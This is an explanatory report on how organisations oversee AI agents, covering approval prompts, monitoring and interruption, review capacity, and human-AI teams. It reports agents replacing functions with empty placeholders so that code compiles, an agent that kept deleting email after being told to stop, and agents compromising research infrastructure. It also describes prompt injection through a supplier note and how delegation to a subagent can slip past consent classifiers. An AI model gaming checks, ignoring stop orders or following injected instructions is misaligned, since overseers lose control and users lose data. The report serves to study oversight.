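An agent can also decide when to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11 per cent were to get approval before acting. Stopping for either of the last two reasons could have saved the branches in the clean-up example. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and an agent that has confidently misread a request has no reason to ask.

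### Prompts that show consequences

A harmful action can look harmless even to someone who reads the approval prompt carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the agent may send files, so the user can't tell from the prompt that sending this file breaks the restriction.

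The Cumulative Consent Ledger builds the approval prompt from a record of what the agent has done. A recorder logs each tool call and its effects without relying on the agent's account. The ledger tracks where the contents of each file may have come from. If the agent writes a new file after reading three others, the new file inherits the history of all three. This can overstate the connection, because the agent may have used only one of them, but it keeps a sensitive source from being missed.

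The prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact action, including the file and recipient. It then gives the combined effect in one sentence, in this case that the attachment contains material from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The prompt includes no judgment on whether the action breaks the restriction, because the reviewer decides that.

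Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
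| All of that, plus the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by the ledger around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Adding the exact details, the restriction and the log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points between the worst prompt and the best. The benefit of the final step, from the log to the ledger, is less certain. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 points lower with the ledger, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. A company could therefore start by showing the exact details and the user's own words, neither of which needs new research.

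A clearer prompt can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also raised their false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' own study, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But the ledger's statements were all correct, and nobody has yet checked whether reviewers would notice a wrong one. An error stated confidently just above the buttons would be easy to accept.

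The ledger did not help with the most complex cases, in which a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

Better prompts also take longer to read and make people refuse more harmless work. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 prompts, of which 100 concern harmful actions, and people approve actions at the rates in the table. Replacing the short description with the ledger would reduce the number of harmful actions approved from 55 to 24, but raise the number of harmless ones refused from about 825 to about 1,400. That is about 19 more mistaken refusals for each additional harmful action stopped, and the extra reading would take about 47 hours. The rates would probably change if harm were that rare, but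 a prompt like the ledger is clearly better suited to a few consequential decisions than to every shell command.

The software behind the ledger may be able to handle many violations without a person. Hossain and colleagues also used it to block actions automatically in simulated tasks with two small open models. Over 120 runs with each model, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 with one and from 58 to 7 with the other. With blocking, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In a separate test of 240 checkpoints, the software marked only eight as uncertain and missed seven of the 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. That would mean very few prompts, as long as the recorder captures everything. When part of the record was missing, the software caught only 64 per cent of the violations that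 depended on earlier steps, and blocking every uncertain case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77 per cent.

### Why approval rates differ so much between studies

These experiments give very different figures for how often people approve something harmful:

| Study and arrangement | Who decided | Harmful prompts | What they saw | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, every action | 34 people without software backgrounds | 7 of 18 | Plain description with the data, recipient or amount | 40% |
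| Yan, own rules | 35 people without software backgrounds | about 6 of 11 | The same | 67% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | Short description | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | Exact action, restriction and consequence | 24% |
| Anthropic, permission prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | Text of the command | 86% |

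The approval rate was lower for the less dangerous actions, at 40 per cent against 86 per cent, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The overreaching actions in Yan's experiment were mostly mild, unlike Anthropic's commands, and some users might have welcomed them. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 per cent allowed the assistant to call the airport, but only 21 per cent allowed it to announce the trip in public. Without the airport call, the group's approval rate would fall from 40 to 32 per cent, so the figure depends heavily on which seven actions the experiment included.

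The participants' jobs differed more than the actions did. Yan told people that their task was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and they had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers were working on code when the prompts interrupted them. The testers also had to interpret a command, whereas Yan's participants read about everyday matters in plain words. Overreach made up more than a third of Yan's prompts, so his participants soon had reason to be suspicious, unlike the testers.

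Fatigue explains only a little of the gap, because most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

Neither figure shows how often people miss harm in general. Yan's 40 per cent is probably too low for a programmer with a deadline, and Anthropic's 86 per cent is probably too high for someone whose only job is to review payments. Yan's participants, like the testers, had nothing of their own at stake. To learn how its own reviewers perform, a company would have to plant harmless test prompts in their normal work, about as rarely as real problems occur. It should also count how often they refuse legitimate requests, as Hossain and colleagues did.

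### Watching with the power to interrupt

The remaining alternative is a human on the loop, who in some products can do more than stop the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent whose user can take over the browser and fix a problem.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this arrangement. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

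Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to monitoring actively. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less positive about the same data, concluding that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but it rose by only four percentage points, and experienced users still let more than nine in ten turns pass without interrupting.

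The rise need not mean that anyone became a better supervisor. A user who approves each action can object by refusing at the prompt, whereas a user who has switched prompts off can only interrupt. Suppose that everybody, new or experienced, interrupts 21 per cent of turns when the agent runs freely and 1 per cent when they approve each action. These two rates are invented, and the calculation treats all sessions as having the same number of turns:

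```
new users:           20% × 21%  +  80% × 1%  =  5%
experienced users:   40% × 21%  +  60% × 1%  =  9%
```

The change in settings alone would then produce the whole increase. Anthropic acknowledges two similar explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the product's default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. To isolate the effect of skill, the company would have to compare new and experienced users on similar tasks with the same settings.

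Users seem to interrupt agents more to steer them than to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that a model classified, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic didn't count the harmful actions that users stopped or missed, so the data can't show how well watching works as a safeguard.

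Agents' work is difficult to watch because some turns are very short and others very long. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a problem. The longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen that long for a rare mistake. On Anthropic's programming interface, 87 per cent of tool calls in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

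Usage records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, appear to show the same retreat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* counts a turn as lightly supervised if the person is active for at most 30 per cent of it. By this measure, 9 per cent of ordinary Claude Code turns were lightly supervised, compared with 83 per cent of the longest 0.1 per cent. But the measure is partly circular, because a turn ends when the person types something, so the person almost inevitably does little during a long one. The records also don't distinguish between a user interrupting and a user adding context.

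Jellyfish Research found that long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 net lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 in long turns with close supervision. A person who returns after a long unsupervised run is too late to stop any of its actions and has to audit a large amount of code instead.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on approval prompts supports this concern, but it does not establish that being able to interrupt agents makes up for approving fewer of their actions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting agents run for longer.

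Interruption also works only if the agent stops when told to. According to Yan, the agent that deleted a safety researcher's email carried on after the researcher told it to stop. Yan proposes a short countdown before some actions, which would then go ahead unless the user cancelled them. In the branch clean-up, even ten seconds would give a user who was watching a chance to read the list. If the user were away, the agent would delete the branches anyway, so Yan suggests countdowns only for actions that can be reversed.

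## How do organisations divide work and authority between people and agents?

An approval prompt or a stop button is useful only if somebody has the job of using it. When one programmer runs one agent, the programmer has that job. Responsibility is less clear when the agent works overnight, submits its work to a colleague or starts other agents, so the organisation has to decide who sets the goal, who can change the agents' permissions, who reviews the work and who can stop the agents.

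### One person directing several agents

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about three of its customers, describes how Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, works with agents. Zhou usually has three or four Claude Code sessions running in auto mode. He sets the goal of each session and checks on them when he needs to. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands in their settings, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, and auto mode's classifier checks the rest. Zhou can stop any session, but he has to be looking at it to see that it needs stopping.

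Zhou takes back control when the work affects other teams. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code for him, he turns auto mode off and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand. All three approve certain kinds of work themselves, whichever agent is doing it. Anthropic chose these customers, so their accounts show that the arrangement can work but not that it is typical.

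### Agents producing finished work for human review

A person can also leave an agent alone and judge only the result. Zhou once ran an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests to look at in the morning. A colleague normally reviews such proposed changes before anyone merges them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company that came to work largely in this way. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The chief technology officer had set a target for the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company also controlled how changes were merged, and late in the study it began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. A human reviewer could hold up a change before it was merged, but stopping it after that required somebody to reverse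 it.

This arrangement protects only against harm that the finished work would cause. If an agent deletes a colleague's branches while doing the work, the reviewer finds out too late to prevent it. The arrangement therefore suits agents that can propose changes but not make them. For example, an agent doing cleanup could submit a list of branches to delete, for the branches' owners to approve.

### An agent that delegates under a person

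Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once.

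Each workflow was a loop that gave tasks to separate instances. One wrote or repaired code, two looked for faults, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewing instances saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. After that he mostly read the agents' output. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the workflow to prevent it from recurring. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to undo each other's work. One put unsaved changes aside and another discarded them. Sumner had an instruction added to the workflow that banned the commands responsible, and he later divided the agents among four copies of the code. Some agents then got the code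 to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so he tightened the rules for the reviewing agents.

These restrictions were only instructions, but the agents followed them well enough. When some of Bun's own tests risked using up the machine's memory, Sumner wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'" and had the operating system limit each process. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

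He could not have read all the code himself. The translation added more than a million lines, and reading them at an assumed 400 lines an hour would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. He relied on the reviewing agents and on Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million individual checks and could run unchanged on the new version. Few projects start with a complete working program to copy and so many tests, so the translation is weak evidence that one person could direct 64 agents on something new.

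Nearly all of this is Sumner's own account of his employer's product, and he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work. The programmer Simon Willison independently confirmed that Anthropic had shipped the new Bun. In July, he searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer, found the names of 563 Rust source files, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). His search doesn't show how many defects it contains.

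| | Parallel sessions at Nuro | Pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied | The Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The engineer | The chief technology officer for total output, developers for their own changes | Sumner |
| Who changes permissions | The engineer, although the company would not sanction skipping permission checks | The company, which decides what can merge without a person | Sumner, through the workflow's instructions and the operating system |
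| Who reviews | The engineer, when he checks in | People, AI reviewers or both | Two agents per change, then the tests, with Sumner reading output |
| Who can stop the work | The engineer; the classifier can block single actions | A reviewer, until the change is merged | Sumner |

### When one agent instructs another

Delegation between agents creates a problem for any control that depends on what the user authorised. In the branch clean-up, it could arise like this:

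1. The user asks an agent to "clean up old branches".
2. The agent lists the remote branches and selects 12 whose names match a pattern.
3. It starts a second agent, called a subagent, and writes it a task: delete these 12 remote branches.
4. The subagent receives the task in the place where a user's message would normally appear.
5. The subagent requests the deletion. An automated reviewer that checks the request against the "user's" message finds an instruction naming both the action and its targets.

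Auto mode's classifier normally requires that kind of instruction before it lifts a block. The user made a vague request and has added nothing to it, but the agent's description of the task now looks like the user's explicit consent. A conscientious agent makes this worse, because a more precise description makes the agent's choice look more like the user's.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at both ends of a handoff. The first check happens when the main agent delegates the task. The classifier can still compare the task with the user's actual words at that point, so it can detect that the agent, not the user, proposed the deletion and block the handoff. The subagent's own tool calls then go through the usual checks.

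The classifier runs the second check when the subagent finishes, because the subagent may have started on a harmless task and then read a file containing an attacker's instructions. This check covers everything the subagent did. If the classifier finds a problem, Claude Code puts a security warning before the results but still passes them to the main agent.

Only the first check could save the branches, because the subagent would already have deleted them by the second. A warning at that point could at most keep the main agent from relying on a compromised result. But the first check depends on judging consent, where the classifier made most of the mistakes Anthropic examined. Organisations that build their own agents could make this judgement easier by including the user's original words with every delegated task and marking what an agent added.

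People can make the same mistake as the subagent's reviewer. A colleague who gets a message from Zhou's account asking for approval to delete 12 branches will probably assume that Zhou wants them deleted. Magnussen's rule about messages helps because it requires a person to confirm the request before anyone else acts on it.

### How the laboratories divide research work

AI companies use agents heavily in their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this use in September 2026. Each company measured its own use, and each had reasons to look advanced to investors and careful to governments.

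Anthropic rated AI's role in its AI research and development on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put 26 per cent of this work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or AL4, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, and close human direction was still the most common arrangement.

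About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, too many for any organisation to have people approve each action. Anthropic reports that an automated monitor screens every action before it runs and that people review only a small selection of cases afterwards. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to its employees'.

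OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. OpenAI adds that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence that people still set the direction, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

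By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 24.8 hours of agent work (3.1 eight-hour days) for every day of human work, or about one agent running day and night for each person at work. Use varied widely between researchers, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices and the top tenth using more than $7,000 each.

The agents still depended on people for longer tasks. OpenAI had a model examine tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and in more than half of the successful ones, somebody had intervened at least once. The figure excludes failed tasks, and interventions ranged from saving a task that was failing to adding a useful detail. Still, an organisation that left such agents to work alone would probably lose some of these successes.

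People at OpenAI also used their authority to stop work. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training and paused some training for two weeks. In August it restricted work on one model, Astra, to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for the affected kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Stopping one project may therefore only move the activity elsewhere, so the order has to specify what else should stop.

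### How much can people review?

Agents can increase the amount of finished work much faster than an organisation can add people to check it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, which the company describes as a case of Amdahl's law. The law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process:

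```
overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

p = share of the time that the faster part used to take
s = how many times faster that part becomes
```

Suppose writing a change takes 70 per cent of the total time and reviewing it takes the other 30. If agents make the writing ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 2.7 times faster (1 / (0.3 + 0.07)). Even if writing took no time, the process would be only 3.3 times faster, unless people also spent less time on review.

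A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, so it accounts for only part of that increase.

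The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which left about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
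| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total tripled, so their number rose roughly ninefold. By April 2026, the company was producing about as many pull requests without human review as it had produced in total in early 2025.

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment about doubled. This does not prove that reviewers became careless, since a silent approval can follow a careful reading. The company kept up by letting more of its work bypass reviews with written comments, not by reviewing faster. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase.

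By a simple calculation, developers have little time to review each change. If every developer has 20 hours a month for review, each change needs one reviewer, and developers review as many changes as they write, then the time for each change is 20 hours divided by the number of changes a developer writes in a month. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
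| Changes to review per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Minutes per change (1,200 ÷ changes) | 57 | 27 |
| Lines in the median change | 35 | 61 |
| Seconds per line | 97 | 27 |
| Minutes per change if people review only 89% and 68% | 64 | 40 |
| Seconds per line in that case | 109 | 39 |

The 20 hours are an assumption, but the percentage fall in time per line doesn't depend on them. If people review everything, the time per line falls by 73 per cent. If they skip as many changes as they did at this company, it still falls by 64 per cent. To keep the original pace and review everything, each developer would need 73 hours a month, nearly half of a 160-hour working month. With less time per line, reviewers will probably miss more defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent about half as long on tasks where they missed a silent defect as on those where they fixed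 it.

The same reasoning limits how many agents one person can supervise:

```
number of agents = review time available /
                   (changes per agent × review time per change)
```

If Zhou's overnight agent produced three pull requests on each of 20 working nights a month, he would have 60 to review. At 57 minutes each, the reviews would take 57 hours, so a person with 20 hours a month for review could complete about a third of them. A person running four such agents has to reduce the agents' output, find other reviewers, or accept that nobody will look closely at most of the work.

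Most organisations will try to use software to help with code review. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review improved quality and speed. They used it to draft comments, understand pull requests and decide what to focus on. The software company StrongDM goes much further and tells its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

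He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality as automated review spread. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not disproportionately likely to follow AI-authored changes with bug fixes. These are coarse measures that would miss a security flaw nobody had noticed yet. Other firms may see a smaller increase in output, because this company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

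### Owners, registers and escalation

An organisation with many agents needs to know which ones it has and whom to call about each of them. A named owner is a person who knows what an agent is for and can change or withdraw its access. An agent register is the list of agents and their owners. Without one, a scheduled agent may keep its access long after the person who set it up has changed jobs. A useful entry for the branch clean-up agent could be short:

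```
Agent:                branch clean-up, shared repository
Owner:                one named engineer, with a named deputy
Goal set by:          the owner
Can do alone:         read branches; propose deletions
Needs approval:       every deletion, from the branch's owner
Permissions changed
by:                   the platform team, never the agent
Can be stopped by:    the owner, the deputy or anyone on call
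Escalate to:          the person on call, if a control blocks
                      three actions in a row
If nobody answers:    the agent stops
Entry expires:        after three months, unless renewed
```

The owner in this entry is the person to contact and is not automatically legally responsible for harm. But the Gusto engineer who checks production work by hand said, "you're still responsible for what happens".

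Some of Anthropic's customers have parts of such a system. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, and Magnussen attributes the company's confidence to standardised workflows and telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do). Vorwerck also reports that Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through one central service, where the company can inspect and restrict them. Both arrangements let the company monitor its agents without relying on each employee to report them, but a few accounts that a vendor chose are weak evidence of how common such practices are. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data on AI research concern what models can do. They propose measures that companies and outside bodies could track, including whether oversight keeps pace with automation.

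An escalation path determines which cases reach a person, and which person they reach. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a small version for Nuro. A model checked each action his agent proposed, approved the routine 90 per cent, and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack. Anthropic's internal monitor, which screens actions before they run, handled more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system examines records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases each week go to people, according to Mint.

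At an assumed hour per case, 50 cases would occupy one or two people, so Anthropic could have somebody read each one properly. But people see only one in every 2,000 flagged records, so the human check depends on whether the automated review picks the right ones. The company could test this by having people read a random sample of the other 99,950.

Separation of roles means that whoever does the work does not also approve it or set its limits. Sumner applied this to agents by having some write code and others review it, and he gives examples of serious memory errors that the reviewers caught in code that had compiled successfully. But separate instances of one model are less independent than two people. A reviewer that never sees the writer's reasoning can't be swayed by it, but may still miss the same kinds of errors.

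Public code gives some idea of how often a second person looks at the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detectable use of AI, and this share stayed steady from early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it.

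The rate fell below 30 per cent for a group that the study calls "fleet operators", who appear to be the people running the most agents. Their rate was already about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so they may always have worked with less supervision than others. Reviews of their changes have still become rarer as their output has become more automated, and for most of these changes no second person has formally checked what the agents did.

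## Do mixed teams do better, and do people keep the skill to supervise?

If people can't look closely at everything agents produce, it matters whether having a person in the team improves the work at all. The answer depends on what the team is compared with. A company that wants to give its staff AI tools needs to know whether people do better with AI than without it. A company deciding whether a person should have the final say over a capable agent it already has needs to know whether the two together do better than the agent alone. Researchers call it "augmentation" when people with AI do better than people alone, and "synergy" only when the combination does better than either people or AI alone.

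### How a team can beat the person and lose to the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that produced both outcomes. People saw an AI's prediction before giving their own answer in two tasks, one about whether hotel reviews were fake and the other about pictures of birds. Both tasks had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

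| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Against the person | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

With hotel reviews, people did much better with the AI than without it, but the AI would have done better still if nobody had overruled it. A person with the final say can correct the AI's errors but can also reject its right answers:

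```
accuracy together = AI's accuracy
                    + errors the person corrects
                    − right answers the person overrules

hotel reviews:  69 = 73 − 4     (4 more overruled than corrected)
birds:          90 = 73 + 17    (17 more corrected than overruled)
```

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain why the same arrangement improved results on the bird task and worsened them on the review task.

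Accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor because it weights every mistake equally. Refusing a harmless command may delay the agent by a few minutes, while stopping it from deleting a colleague's branches may save weeks of work. A team can therefore be better off with a supervisor even if the supervisor lowers its accuracy.

### What the pooled experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not involve generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did the same for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better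 than about 70 per cent of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 could test for synergy |
| Person with AI, against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

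The figures in brackets are 95 per cent intervals. The two sets of papers barely overlap, but in both, people usually do better with AI than without it, and a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two would alone.

The 2024 analysis found a statistically significant difference between decision tasks and creation tasks. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing or making pictures, it did better by 0.19, but this estimate rested on only 34 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, which includes zero. Supervising an agent mostly involves deciding whether to approve, refuse or interrupt, so the result for decision tasks is the relevant one.

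Whether people or the AI performed better at the start mattered even more. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, while adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks will shift from gains to losses unless people find better ways to combine their work with the AI's.

One promising approach is to give people and AI separate parts of the job. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI offered an answer and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned subtasks in advance. The 2026 analysis included more experiments that divided the work, and doing so was associated with better results on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further study, because they did not correct for the number of factors they examined and the experiments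 that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Another possibility is that people need to learn how reliable the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers from 2024 and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with synergy when participants also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A programmer who approves a command seldom gets such feedback unless something visibly breaks.

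The 2026 analysis deserves more weight than its predecessor because it covers the kind of AI that agents run on, but it too has weaknesses. Its evidence on synergy comes from only the 54 of its 451 experiments that measured the AI working alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so the experiments lag behind the newest models. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is of little use for predicting the result in any particular job.

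The analysis itself involved people supervising agents. Agents screened 15,495 records, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on a different company's model checked another 30 papers for wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. It found none, but finding no errors in a sample of 30 is compatible with errors in up to about 10 per cent of papers.

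### People and AI on workplace tasks

Two large field experiments recorded in detail what people and AI did together, which pooled experiments do not show. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people in the United States make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked for 40 minutes with a partner, either another participant or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones. It could not submit an advertisement, so a person had the final say on each one.

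People with an agent submitted 50 per cent more advertisements per person than people in human pairs. The published totals imply that each pair still made more as a team, about 7.6 advertisements compared with about 5.8 for a person with an agent. Independent raters scored the text from human–AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the pictures 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in clicks, cost per click or reading time.

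People with an agent also moved from writing towards directing, making 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves and sending 56 per cent more messages. Their advertisements resembled one another more than those from pairs of people did. The experiment shows that an agent can replace one of two people on this task with little loss of quality. It can't test for augmentation or synergy, because it had no group of people working alone and none of agents working alone.

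*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic setting. It studied 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, in one-day workshops between May and July 2024. They worked on real problems from their own business units, either alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial colleague. Half of the individuals and pairs had a chat tool built on GPT-4, which answered prompts but did not act on its own. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had produced them or how.

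| Working arrangement | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

The result is clear evidence that individuals do better work with AI than without it. The evidence for pairs is weaker, because the difference between pairs with and without AI could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce outstanding work, with about 15 per cent of their proposals ranked in the top tenth, compared with 6 per cent for individuals without AI. There was no AI-only group, so the result doesn't show whether the tool would have done as well without a professional.

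The workshops also measured how well people judged ideas, separately from how well they produced them. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and participants with AI about 37 per cent of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average, because AI had improved the ideas people were choosing from. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suspect that AI tends to affirm what its users propose, or that people know an idea less well when they did not fully work it out themselves. A drop in judgement is harder to offset for a supervisor, who contributes judgement and not ideas.

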